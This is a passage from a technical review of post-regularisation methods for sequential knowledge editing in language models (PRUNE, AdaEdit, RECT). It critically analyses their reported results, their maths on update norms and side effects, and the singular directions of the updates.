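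MEND benefited much less from PRUNE. It did severe damage after about 10 edits, and PRUNE delayed this only to about 20. Ma and colleagues conclude that the base editor limits how much PRUNE can help.

Ma and colleagues also report that larger models suffer more. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL had changed little, while LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 scored close to zero. Three models of different designs are too few to establish a trend with size. How the edits are grouped also matters a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3 in batches of 100, and the model stayed stable for about 1,000 edits. Those edits required about ten weight updates, whereas adding 300 facts one at a time requires 300. Ma and colleagues left batch editing to future work.

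The baselines may also be unreliable, because the experiments used EasyEdit, a toolkit whose developers announced in November 2024 that they had fixed computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT. It is unclear whether those bugs affected the PRUNE experiments.

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues compare a single application of PRUNE with several during the run, using ROME on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact.

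| Edits | PRUNE applied | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | once | 99.0 | 92.0 | 74.1 | 22.6 |
| 100 | several times | 100.0 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 23.0 |
| 500 | once | 56.8 | 46.1 | 72.3 | 17.9 |
| 500 | several times | 84.6 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 23.0 |

When PRUNE is applied only once, after 500 edits, efficacy and generality on CounterFact are close to the 50% expected by chance. Applying it several times during editing preserves most of the edits. A likely reason is that, with a single application at the end, ROME computes the later edits on an already damaged model, and shrinking the singular values afterwards can't recover the updates it would have computed on an undamaged one.

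### Results with concepts

Ma and colleagues also used ROME to edit LLaMA-2 on ConceptEdit, a dataset in which each edit changes the definition of a concept. The damage appeared sooner than it had with factual edits. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Edits | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Question answering | Language inference | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
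| 20 | ROME | 49.2 | 52.6 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 24.7 | 75.1 |
| 20 | ROME + PRUNE | 75.7 | 58.4 | 71.7 | 23.4 | 63.5 | 89.4 |
| 50 | ROME | 55.4 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| 50 | ROME + PRUNE | 56.5 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 25.3 | 50.5 | 85.2 |
| 100 | ROME | 28.3 | 30.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| 100 | ROME + PRUNE | 46.2 | 42.3 | 64.1 | 21.5 | 53.2 | 90.8 |
| 200 | ROME | 10.1 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
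| 200 | ROME + PRUNE | 35.8 | 35.0 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 46.2 | 72.9 |

After 200 edits, PRUNE raises efficacy from 10.1 to 35.8 and locality from 5.3 to 46.7, but nearly two thirds of the edits still fail.

The scores at 50 edits are more informative because efficacy is almost the same with and without PRUNE. With PRUNE, locality is 73.2 rather than 19.9, question answering is 25.3 rather than 1.5, and generality is slightly lower. This kind of comparison is missing from the RECT experiments, and it shows that PRUNE does more than give up edits to preserve abilities. However, Ma and colleagues did not compare PRUNE with multiplying the whole accumulated update by a constant, so the results don't show that singular values are the right thing to shrink.

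ConceptEdit also tests whether a concept's instances change along with its definition. They mostly did not, with or without PRUNE. The model could learn a new definition and still treat the old instances as part of the concept.

The language inference task has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. With PRUNE, the model scores near that level from 50 edits onward, which may only mean that it still answers "true" or "false". A score of zero probably means that it no longer gives either answer.

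The reasoning column is supposed to show how many school mathematics problems the model solves from the GSM8K dataset. Scores near 90% are implausible for LLaMA-2 7B. The figures for GPT-2 XL are also strange. The appendix reports a score of about 30% after 100 edits with PRUNE, whereas *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports 1.4% for the unedited model.

The prompt is the likely explanation. It contains the question, the words "Let's think step by step", a slot labelled "HINT", and then an instruction to give the answer in numerals. Gu and colleagues used the same prompt for RECT, and neither team explains what fills the slot. If it were the model's own reasoning, GPT-2 XL should still fail nearly every problem. GSM8K includes a worked solution for each problem, so the hint may well be that solution, in which case the model only has to copy the final number. A high score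 would then not be evidence of mathematical reasoning, though a fall to zero would still indicate serious damage.

### Is the condition number the cause?

Ma and colleagues plotted the condition number alongside the task scores for LLaMA-2, and a steep rise in the condition number often came with a rapid fall in the scores. This is only a correlation, and any quantity that grows with the number of edits would show a similar one. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) finds the same pattern for the norm, a measure of the overall size of a matrix's entries. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the edited matrices rose under four editing methods as the scores on eight tasks fell. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm rose with every edit when MEMIT or AlphaEdit changed LLaMA-3-8B.

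The rescue of LLaMA-2 after 100 MEMIT edits is stronger evidence than these correlations because Ma and colleagues intervened on the weights. But shrinking the largest singular values of D lowers the condition number, the size of the update and its side effects together. The experiment therefore shows that the oversized directions do harm, but not that they do it by raising the condition number. Testing that would require changing the condition number while keeping the size of the side effects fixed.

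The size of a matrix does not reliably predict its effect on real inputs. In the study of norm growth, the outputs of the edited layers became smaller on average while the weights grew. An upper bound is set by the worst possible input, and ordinary text may contain few inputs like it.

The harm an update does also depends on its direction. Zhang and colleagues sorted the singular directions of LLaMA-3-8B's original weights into ten groups, from strongest to weakest, and added random changes of equal norm to each group in turn. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced scores on language-understanding tasks, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect. PRUNE shrinks an update without changing its directions or checking whether they overlap with W's strongest ones. It can therefore leave a moderate change in a sensitive direction at full size while shrinking a larger change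 that does little harm.

The most direct test would be to measure ‖Dk‖ for keys from ordinary text before and after applying PRUNE. Ma and colleagues looked at the layer's values only for edited facts. For everything else, they report the condition number, which PRUNE lowers, and the behaviour of the whole model.

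## AdaEdit: rebuilding the update from a few sparse directions

AdaEdit deletes parts of an update, as RECT does, and works on the update's singular directions, as PRUNE does. Unlike both, it then scales what is left back up to the original size. It grew out of AdaPLE (Adaptive Precise LLM Editing), a method from Li and Chu (2024). Their paper, *Can We Continually Edit Language Models?*, attributes the failure of long editing runs to interference between edits.

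### AdaPLE and interference between edits

Li and Chu studied how a model forgets earlier edits as new ones arrive, which they call knowledge attenuation. They think this happens partly because the updates overlap. When two updates are added, the squared size of the total is

‖Δ₁ + Δ₂‖² = ‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² + 2⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩

The inner product ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. If it is zero, the updates are perpendicular, and if it is positive, they reinforce each other. Li and Chu compared ten MEMIT updates by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two updates divided by the product of their sizes, and found them somewhat similar.

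Li and Chu first tried keeping only the 20% of entries in each update with the largest absolute values. This did not hurt edits of 100, 200 or 500 facts on LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-J, and it reduced forgetting somewhat over 1,000 sequential edits. But the updates remained about as similar to one another as before. They therefore deleted each entry at random with probability p instead, and multiplied the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p) to keep each entry's expected value unchanged. This made the updates much less similar, and values of p between 0.7 and 0.9 reduced forgetting the most.

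The drop in similarity is misleading, however. If the deletions in two updates are independent, their inner product stays the same on average. What changes is their size. With p = 0.8, the squared size of each update grows fivefold on average, so the cosine similarity falls to about a fifth of its old value while the overlap remains. The extra size is random noise, and it also affects unrelated inputs. If Δ̂ is the thinned update, the average squared side effect on a key k is

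E‖Δ̂k‖² = ‖Δk‖² + p/(1 − p) · Σᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²kⱼ²

This is at least as large as the original side effect and usually larger. Li and Chu's theoretical argument covers only the average of Δ̂, which random deletion preserves, and not the variation around it.

AdaPLE nevertheless scored higher with random deletion than without it. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2, removing random deletion lowered efficacy from 97.8 to 96.6, generality from 96.4 to 94.7 and locality from 82.3 to 81.1. The differences were larger at 10,000 edits, but those edits may not have been sequential. AdaPLE's scores at 10,000 edits match those in the paper's main comparison on LLaMA-2. In the corresponding comparison on GPT-J, MEMIT has the same scores that Meng and colleagues reported for 10,000 facts edited in one batch. Li and Chu say that AdaPLE reduces forgetting only to a certain extent.

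AdaPLE also adds a term to MEMIT's objective that is meant to push the layer's output away from the old value. The published formula solves a different objective, in which the same key should produce both the new value and the negative of the old value, so the best compromise is halfway between the two. AdaEdit leaves this term out.

### Norm growth and sparsity in Llama-2

In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) first measured how the weights of Llama-2 7B change during a long run of edits. The table gives the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of one edited matrix under each editor.

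| Edits | ROME: norm | MEMIT: norm | MEMIT: largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.1 | 116.6 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 118.3 | 116.9 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 142.6 | 118.3 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 269.5 | 121.7 | 0.70 |
| 500 | not reported | 6,307 | 152.1 |
| 1,000 | not reported | 9,291 | 199.8 |

The MEMIT figures are for layer 7. After 1,000 edits, the norms of the other edited layers ranged from 363 in layer 4 to 12,824 in layer 8.

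Under MEMIT, the norm rises by only 4% over the first 100 edits but is more than 50 times as large by the 500th. Ma and colleagues saw a similar jump on the same model. In both cases, the later updates were probably much larger than the early ones, perhaps because the model was already breaking down. A norm of 9,291 is therefore a clear sign that the model collapsed, but only weak evidence of why.

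Li and Chu also repeated the deletion experiment with MEMIT and 500 facts. Keeping 20% of the entries did not hurt overall editing performance, whether those were the largest entries or a random selection. They conclude that the update is "intrinsically sparse" and that at least 80% of its entries are redundant.

The result for random deletion is evidence against sparsity. If a few entries carried the edit, deleting 80% of all entries at random would remove most of those few, and the edit would usually fail. An edit that survives is more likely to be spread over many entries. In Llama-2 7B, each number in the layer's output is a sum of 11,008 products. Keeping a random fifth of them and multiplying by five, as in AdaPLE, gives roughly the same sum. If all the products were equal, the typical error would be about 2%. Real products differ and partly cancel, so the error is larger, but an edit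 with a wide margin can tolerate it. The update is redundant, but that does not mean a small set of entries holds the new fact.

The result for the largest entries also helps answer whether dividing by the original weight improves the choice of entries, a question RECT left open. Gu and colleagues found that keeping the 20% with the largest relative changes removed too much, whereas Li and Chu kept the 20% with the largest absolute changes without harm. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the largest absolute changes account for about 65% of the update's squared size, and the largest relative changes for only 39%. This suggests that absolute size is the better criterion, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

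The last property that Li and Chu describe, low rank, follows from MEMIT's formula. The update is the product of two thin matrices, one with a column per fact and the other with a row per fact, so a batch of n facts produces an update with at most n non-zero singular values, even though the matrix is 4,096 by 11,008.

### Changing the target

One part of AdaEdit acts before the update is computed, so it is not post-regularisation. MEMIT searches for a change to a layer's whole output vector, which is the sum of the attention output, the feed-forward output and the layer's input. But MEMIT then edits W, which produces only the feed-forward output. AdaEdit instead adjusts the attention and feed-forward outputs separately during the search and uses the feed-forward result as the target for W.

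AdaPLE already did this, following an earlier editor called PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer). To justify it, Li and Chu made 500 independent MEMIT edits with each of three targets: the whole vector, the attention output and the feed-forward output. The feed-forward targets were the least similar to one another. They were also much smaller than the attention targets, which should produce smaller updates.

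This change may account for much of AdaEdit's stability. In Li and Chu's measurements on Llama-2, 1,000 PMET edits changed the norm of each edited layer by no more than 1.5%. However, their main results do not include PMET, so they do not show how well this kind of target works without the rebuilding step.

### Rebuilding the update

The part of AdaEdit that counts as post-regularisation takes the finished update Δ and performs four steps:

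1. Compute the singular value decomposition of Δ and keep the r largest singular values σᵢ, with their output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ.
2. In each uᵢ and vᵢ, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply each thinned vector by whatever factor restores its original length, giving u′ᵢ and v′ᵢ.
4. Add up σᵢu′ᵢv′ᵢᵀ over the r directions to get the new update.

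Li and Chu do not give the values of r and k but refer readers to the EasyEdit toolkit's settings, so it is unclear how sparse the rebuilt updates are. Each direction can change at most k² entries of W, because it affects only the entries where k rows and k columns intersect.

An update for a single fact has only one direction, so step 1 discards nothing, whatever the value of r. In AdaEdit's main experiment, Li and Chu added 3,000 facts one at a time, so only the thinning and rescaling could have made a difference.

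A small example shows what those two steps do. Suppose an update has one direction, with v = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and leave u unchanged for simplicity. With k = 1, thinning leaves (0.8, 0, 0, 0), and rescaling turns this into (1, 0, 0, 0). The update's effect on a key is proportional to the inner product of v and the key, so three keys fare very differently:

| Key | Effect before | Effect after |
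|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.8 | 1 |
| (1, −2, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The edit overshoots by 25% if the first key belongs to the edited fact, and loses 44% of its strength if the second key does. The third key, which had no side effect before, now has one. Restoring the length of v therefore does not restore the edit, and it can make a side effect worse by enlarging the surviving entries.

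Rescaling also keeps the norm of a single-fact update exactly the same, whereas RECT and PRUNE limit damage mainly by making the change to the weights smaller. For a batch, the thinned directions are no longer perpendicular, so the norm of the total update may grow or shrink. This step also doesn't shrink the strongest directions, which PRUNE treats as the source of the damage.

Rebuilding the updates might reduce their overlap, since two single-fact updates have an inner product of zero if they change no rows in common, or no columns in common. But nothing in the procedure steers different edits towards different rows or columns. In the AdaPLE experiments, keeping the largest entries left the updates about as similar as before, possibly because the same rows and columns tend to have large entries in many updates. Li and Chu do not report how much the rebuilt updates overlap.

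A history term addresses overlap more directly because it uses the keys of earlier edits. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that adding a history term to MEMIT makes the accumulated update smaller if successive updates do not oppose each other. AdaEdit's published formula has no history term, so the rebuilding step does not account for which directions earlier edits used.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that edits are sparse within singular directions. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo selected edits without undoing the rest. They took the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix, trained a separate factor between 0 and 1 for each entry of the singular vectors, and restored the vectors' lengths as AdaEdit does. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model still gave the edited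 answer for 74% of the edits they wanted to keep, compared with only 21% when they deleted the strongest directions altogether.

Different edits can therefore be partly separated entry by entry, at least when there are not too many of them. But Jiang and colleagues trained their factors on prompts about the facts they wanted to undo, while AdaEdit keeps the largest entries without such information. Jiang and colleagues' results do not show that the largest entries are the right ones to keep.

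### Separating the two parts

Li and Chu did not test AdaEdit without the new target or without the rebuilding step. In their closest test, they added the rebuilding step to ordinary MEMIT and made 500 edits to Llama-2 7B. MEMIT's performance held up much better with this step than without it, and better than when they instead kept the largest 20% of entries or a random selection. So the rebuilding step helps over a few hundred edits, at least on this model.

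Other researchers later tested it without the new target as well. Liu and colleagues tested it among other methods in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, where the benefit lasted only a few hundred edits. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu and colleagues added it to HSE, a version of MEMIT with a history term, and made 10,000 edits one at a time. On GPT-J with CounterFact, efficacy rose slightly, from 26.7 to 30.5, and locality rose from 2.4 to 2.9. On LLaMA-3 with ZsRE, efficacy fell from 90.2 to 83.7.

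The new target does not seem enough on its own either. In the *Rethinking* experiments, PMET's efficacy on LLaMA-3 was 79.7% after 300 single-fact edits on CounterFact and zero by 6,000. Yet Li and Chu report that AdaEdit still performs relatively well after 10,000 edits. Either the two parts work far better together than separately, or something else in their setup matters. Testing AdaEdit with each part removed in turn would help settle this.

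### Editing results after 3,000 edits

The main comparison uses Llama-3 8B and 3,000 CounterFact edits. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, so it falls when the text is repetitive.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.3 | 11.5 | 88.7 | 632.8 |
| MEND | 13.6 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 362.0 |
| ROME | 18.6 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 276.1 |
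| MEMIT | 27.5 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 342.3 |
| PRUNE | 52.8 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 423.6 |
| RECT | 76.7 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 482.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 90.9 | 68.5 | 584.3 |
| AdaEdit | 97.3 | 91.2 | 68.2 | 612.4 |

AdaEdit does far better than RECT and PRUNE but is almost level with AlphaEdit, which builds its constraint into the calculation. Li and Chu state that AdaEdit outperforms every baseline across the metrics, although AlphaEdit has slightly higher locality. The only sizeable difference between the two methods is in fluency, and it is doubtful because an appendix repeats the comparison with different figures for AlphaEdit: 96.4 for efficacy, 91.6 for generality, 67.5 for locality and 609.3 for fluency. With these figures, the fluency gap shrinks from 28 points to 3. AlphaEdit's efficacy and locality scores also differ more between the main table and the appendix than they differ from AdaEdit's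 scores in the main table.

Both methods also lose about 20 points of locality. AdaEdit keeps the edits and much of the model's other knowledge, but it still changes some unrelated answers.

The weaker methods' scores are hard to interpret because the table seems to mix two scoring rules. On CounterFact's usual two-answer test, a broken model that ignored the question would always favour the same answer, so its efficacy and locality would add up to about 100. ROME's add up to only 20. Scores this low make more sense if an answer counts only when it is the model's top choice. But the unedited model's efficacy of 10.3% doesn't fit that stricter rule. Liu and colleagues used the rule in the *Geometry-Aware* experiments and found efficacy below 1% for all three unedited models, including LLaMA-3.

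The comparison with PRUNE has another weakness. Li and Chu could not find public code for PRUNE, so they wrote their own version. They say they set its "threshold for retaining eigenvalues" to e, but in the original method e is a base for the logarithm. If their description matches their code, they tested a different method. On ZsRE, their version scored zero on every measure, while plain MEMIT had an efficacy of 21.2.

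RECT's scores are more encouraging than its own paper would suggest. Gu and colleagues tested its effect on abilities over only 20 edits, but here, after 3,000, it preserves much more than MEMIT of both the edits and the unrelated answers. Li and Chu do not say which base editor they used for RECT. If it was MEMIT, the table is evidence that a simple filter can help well beyond a few hundred edits.

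### General abilities after 5,000 edits

Li and Chu measured general abilities after 5,000 edits, using MMLU (multiple-choice exams), BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. The table gives their main results for Llama-3 8B as percentages.

| Benchmark | Unedited | MEND | ROME, MEMIT and PRUNE | AlphaEdit | AdaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
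| MMLU | 69.3 | 68.8 | 0 | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| BBH | 64.2 | 63.3 | 0 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 57.4 | 56.2 | 0 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.3 | 74.9 | 0 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3 | 76.0 | 0 | 72.3 | 71.6 |

AdaEdit loses two to five points on each benchmark, which is a small drop for 5,000 edits. It scores higher than AlphaEdit on three of the five and slightly lower on the other two. The appendix again gives different scores for AlphaEdit, and there AdaEdit scores higher on all five. For instance, AlphaEdit's BBH score is 62.2 in one table and 57.3 in the other.

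RECT is missing from the ability results for all three models, even though it is meant to protect general abilities and came third in the editing comparison. ROME, MEMIT and PRUNE score zero on everything, so AlphaEdit is the only other method in the table that both edits the model and keeps its abilities. The table therefore gives little evidence on whether AdaEdit is better than other forms of post-regularisation.

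The results for GPT-2 XL are also much worse than those for Llama-3. AdaEdit lowers its MMLU score from 21.0 to 11.5 and its TriviaQA score from 5.4 to 0.6. GPT-2 XL already scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so the drop there may partly reflect a failure to answer in the required format. Still, these results do not fit the claim that AdaEdit maintains general abilities.

MEND has the highest ability scores of any edited Llama-3 model, but its editing results show severe damage. After 3,000 edits, its locality had fallen to 12.6 and its text had become highly repetitive. Its efficacy was only 13.6, barely above the unedited model's 10.3, but the damage rules out the explanation that MEND kept the model's abilities by hardly changing it. A model in that state should not be able to write out nearly as many correct solutions to mathematics problems as the original, let alone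 after another 2,000 edits. On GPT-2 XL, MEND's scores on four of the five benchmarks match the unedited model's to every printed digit, although its locality on CounterFact had dropped from 77.9 to 3.4. The models in the ability tests therefore can't have been damaged in the way the editing results show, and Li and Chu do not explain the discrepancy.

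## What a constraint on the finished update can guarantee

RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit all alter an update without using the keys of the text that the edit should not affect. For a single layer, a short calculation relates the size of an update to its side effects, and so shows how much limiting that size can guarantee.

### The average disturbance at one layer

An update Δ changes the output for a key k by Δk. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over the keys of ordinary text (the C in MEMIT's formula is this average times a constant). The average squared length of the change, or disturbance for short, is then

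E‖Δk‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

Here E is the average over keys, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula holds because ‖Δk‖² = tr(Δkkᵀ Δᵀ) and Δ is the same for every key, so only kkᵀ needs averaging.

C has a set of perpendicular directions c₁, c₂, … that it stretches by factors λ₁, λ₂, … without turning them. These factors are its eigenvalues, and each one measures how heavily ordinary keys use that direction. In these terms,

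tr(ΔCΔᵀ) = λ₁‖Δc₁‖² + λ₂‖Δc₂‖² + … ≤ λmax‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ, which equals ‖Δc₁‖² + ‖Δc₂‖² + …. Making an update smaller therefore always lowers the ceiling, λmax‖Δ‖². But the disturbance itself can still rise, if what remains of the update responds more strongly to the directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

The ceiling leaves a lot of room for this to happen. In *Geometry-Aware*, Liu and colleagues found that the top 1% of the keys' singular values made up over 23% of the total, so λmax is at least 23 times the average eigenvalue. An update that responded to a random input direction would, on average, cause less than a twenty-third of the disturbance that the ceiling allows. Updates from ROME and MEMIT should be even further below the ceiling, because C⁻¹ steers them away from the heavily used directions.

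In the formulation used in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ROME's update already has the smallest disturbance of any update that makes the full edit. That minimum is ‖r‖²/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where r is the residual, and a later step can reduce the disturbance further only by giving up some of the edit.

The average change can also be small even when the change on a rare topic is large. If one key in 10,000 has a squared change 1,000 times the average, it accounts for only a tenth of the total disturbance.

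### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the three methods can differ. Take

W = [[1, 4], [2, 1]] and Δ = [[10, −5], [0, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The edited key is (1, 0), and two unrelated keys are (1, 2) and (0, 1). Only the first number in the output changes. It changes by 10 for the edited key, by 0 for (1, 2), where the two entries cancel, and by −5 for (0, 1).

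RECT with k = 25 keeps one of the four entries. The relative changes in the top row are 10/1 = 10 and 5/4 = 1.25, so RECT keeps the 10 and deletes the −5.

Δ has a single non-zero singular value, 11.18, while the largest singular value of W is 4.41. With α = e, PRUNE lowers Δ's singular value from 11.18 to 5.34, which multiplies the whole update by 0.478.

When AdaEdit's rebuilding step keeps one direction and one entry per vector, it reduces the input direction (0.89, −0.45) to (0.89, 0) and rescales it to (1, 0). The rebuilt update has 11.18 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

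The last two columns of the table assume that the unrelated keys are equally common.

| Update | Edited key (1, 0) | Key (1, 2) | Key (0, 1) | Disturbance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 | 0 | −5 | 12.5 | 364 |
| RECT | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 291 |
| PRUNE | 4.78 | 0 | −2.39 | 2.9 | 83 |
| AdaEdit's rebuilding | 11.18 | 11.18 | 0 | 62.5 | 364 |

RECT lowers the upper bound by 20% but makes the disturbance four times as large. AdaEdit's rebuilding leaves the upper bound unchanged and makes the disturbance five times as large. PRUNE lowers both, but the edit loses more than half of its strength, and multiplying Δ by 0.478 would have had exactly the same effect.

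Whether RECT and AdaEdit lower the disturbance depends on how common each unrelated key is. RECT would lower it if (1, 2) made up less than a fifth of the unrelated keys, and AdaEdit's rebuilding would lower it if (1, 2) made up less than a sixth.

Base editors are designed to create cancellations like the one on (1, 2). If the two unrelated keys are equally common, ROME's formula gives a top row of (10, −4) for this edit. The −4 offsets most of the 10 on keys like (1, 2).

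### Guarantees that hold for every key

Unlike RECT and AdaEdit, PRUNE cannot enlarge the side effect on any key at its layer, as long as its function F never raises a singular value. F meets this condition if ln α is at least 1/σmax, where σmax is W's largest singular value, because the slope of F above σmax, 1/(σ ln α), then never exceeds 1. For the values of α that Ma and colleagues used, this requires σmax to be at least about 5.5 (α = 1.2), 2.5 (α = 1.5) or 1 (α = e).

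In the example above, σmax is 4.41, so the condition holds for α = e but not for α = 1.2. Ma and colleagues' linear alternative to the logarithm never raises a singular value.

This guarantee, like any other that covers every key, restricts the form g(Δ) can take. Suppose that ‖g(Δ)k‖ ≤ ‖Δk‖ for every k. If Δ has the same effect on two keys, it maps their difference to zero, so g(Δ) must do the same. Therefore g(Δ)k depends only on Δk, and g(Δ) must equal MΔ for some matrix M that never lengthens a vector. In PRUNE, M shrinks the output directions that correspond to the oversized singular values.

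An update for a single fact has the form raᵀ, where aᵀk determines how strongly a key k triggers it. Multiplying by M changes r but not a. If the update moved Blum's output 5% as much as Darrieux's before the multiplication, it still does afterwards, though both outputs move less. So for a single fact, an operation that is safe for every key cannot reduce the side effects relative to the edit. To do that it would have to change a, as RECT and AdaEdit do, but without keys there is no way to check whether the change helps.

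PRUNE can do more with an accumulated update, because different keys trigger different directions. Shrinking a few directions can leave some edits almost untouched while greatly reducing the disturbance elsewhere. The guarantee still covers the edited keys, so PRUNE cannot move their outputs further from the original values than the full update does. This is compatible with the finding that PRUNE recovered old edits. After many later edits, the output for an old edit can be far from both its original value and its target, and shrinking the total change can bring it closer to the target.

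### Later layers

These results concern one matrix and the keys it receives. MEMIT edits several layers, and a change to an early layer alters the keys that reach the next ones. If the key at a later layer changes from k to k̃, its output changes by

(W + Δ)k̃ − Wk = W(k̃ − k) + Δk̃

Shrinking Δ at this layer does not reduce the first term, which can be large even when Δ is zero. The two terms can also partly cancel, and then shrinking Δ makes the total change larger.

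*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports this dependence between layers in a sequential method designed to give the same weights as one large batch. The equivalence is exact if the keys and residuals at each layer stay fixed. When edits to earlier layers changed them and the target values came from the original model, the sequential method's efficacy on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for the batch. Computing the targets from the current model raised the sequential method's efficacy to 93.8%. The dependence had a modest effect here, but this method limits weight changes much better than ordinary sequential MEMIT does.

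Unedited layers also receive altered inputs. *Norm Anchors* compared a model's internal vectors for 1,000 factual prompts outside the edits, before and after editing with MEMIT. After 100 edits the vectors had shifted and spread out, and after 500 the change was far greater. Liu and colleagues suggest that later layers then receive inputs unlike those they handled in training. If so, a small disturbance at the edited layer does not guarantee a small change in the answer. Even in a model that editing has not damaged, a slight shift can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

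### Later edits

A constraint applied to one update also cannot control how large the next one will be. The *Norm Anchors* paper offers an explanation of why updates tend to grow. For ROME's formula with the identity matrix in place of C, an edit changes the squared norm of the weights exactly as follows:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The weights grow whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the experiments, the average squared length of both values rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², but more steeply for the new value. Larger weights therefore led to longer new values, which made the weights larger still. If this relationship holds throughout a run, the norm of the weights grows roughly exponentially with the number of edits.

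In measurements with MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly, which fits this pattern. The fit alone would be weak evidence for the mechanism, but Liu and colleagues also intervened on it by rescaling each target value to a typical length in the unedited model. The norm then stayed much closer to its starting value.

Limiting each update slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose the change in value, v_new − v_old, is perpendicular to the old value. Halving the update then adds only a quarter as much to ‖W‖², so the weights take about four times as many edits to reach a given norm. The growth is still exponential as long as target values continue to lengthen with the weights. Each edit also has only half its intended strength. A method can therefore clearly help over 200 edits and still fail before 10,000.

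Studies disagree on how steadily the norm grows. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* found that it rose with every edit in runs of up to 10,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B, reaching over ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. In the *Rethinking* experiments, which added one fact at a time, the norm sometimes fell sharply from one edit to the next, especially in GPT-J. In the formula above, the norm falls if the new value is shorter than the old one, which could easily happen once earlier edits have made the old values abnormally long.

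### Do the largest directions hold the edit or the damage?

PRUNE and AdaEdit are based on opposite assumptions about the update's largest singular values. Ma and colleagues think they often hold redundant information from overfitting, so PRUNE shrinks them. Li and Chu treat them as the content of the edit, so AdaEdit keeps them and discards the smaller ones.

Both views can be right, because AdaEdit decomposes each new update, while PRUNE decomposes the sum of all the updates. A direction can be a minor part of every update and still dominate the sum if all the updates share it.

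Suppose that each of 100 single-fact updates has the form raᵀ, where r and a are unit vectors. Both vectors have a component of 0.3 in a direction common to all the edits, and the rest lies in directions that no other edit uses. Any two of these updates are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.008. Yet their sum has one singular value of 9.9, while its other 99 nonzero singular values are 0.91, because only the common parts add up. AdaEdit would keep the single direction of each update, which is mostly specific to its fact. PRUNE would shrink the common direction of the sum once its singular value exceeded W's largest, and leave the fact-specific directions unchanged.

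The example also shows that updates can build up over many edits even when pairs of them have low similarity, which Li and Chu take as a sign of little interference.

The two views do conflict if AdaEdit is applied to a batch of edits. If one batch update had the singular values above and AdaEdit kept the ten strongest directions, it would keep the common direction and lose 90 of the 99 others. MEMIT's formula corrects for some of the overlap within a batch, so the singular values of real updates may be more even than these.

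Both can also be right if a direction contains real content but is too strong. In Ma and colleagues' example of the same edit repeated N times, the largest direction is the edit at N times its proper strength. Shrinking it removes the excess and leaves the fact in place. PRUNE suits this case because it never deletes a direction and, when ln α meets the condition above, never shrinks one below σmax.

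Research on undoing edits gives some support to this reading. Jiang and colleagues build on a finding by Youssef and colleagues (2026) that the strongest singular directions of an edited matrix hold most of the information about its edits. Removing those directions can erase the edits and move the model's output back towards that of the unedited model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large directions are mostly redundant. However, PRUNE only shrinks large directions, and the finding concerns the edited matrix W + D, whose strongest directions need not match those of the accumulated update D.

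A better test would decompose both the individual updates and their sum from the same run. If most edits shared the sum's strongest directions, and removing those directions did little harm to any particular fact, that would support PRUNE's account of the sum without contradicting AdaEdit's account of each update.

### Bounds on weight growth

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues derived limits on how large the edited weights can become over a sequence of t edits. *Rethinking* covers four kinds of editing. History-free methods calculate each update without regard to earlier edits, and history-regularised methods include the history term. Batch-equivalent editing gives the same weights as making all the edits so far in a single batch. Post-regularised methods apply one of these three and then constrain the result.

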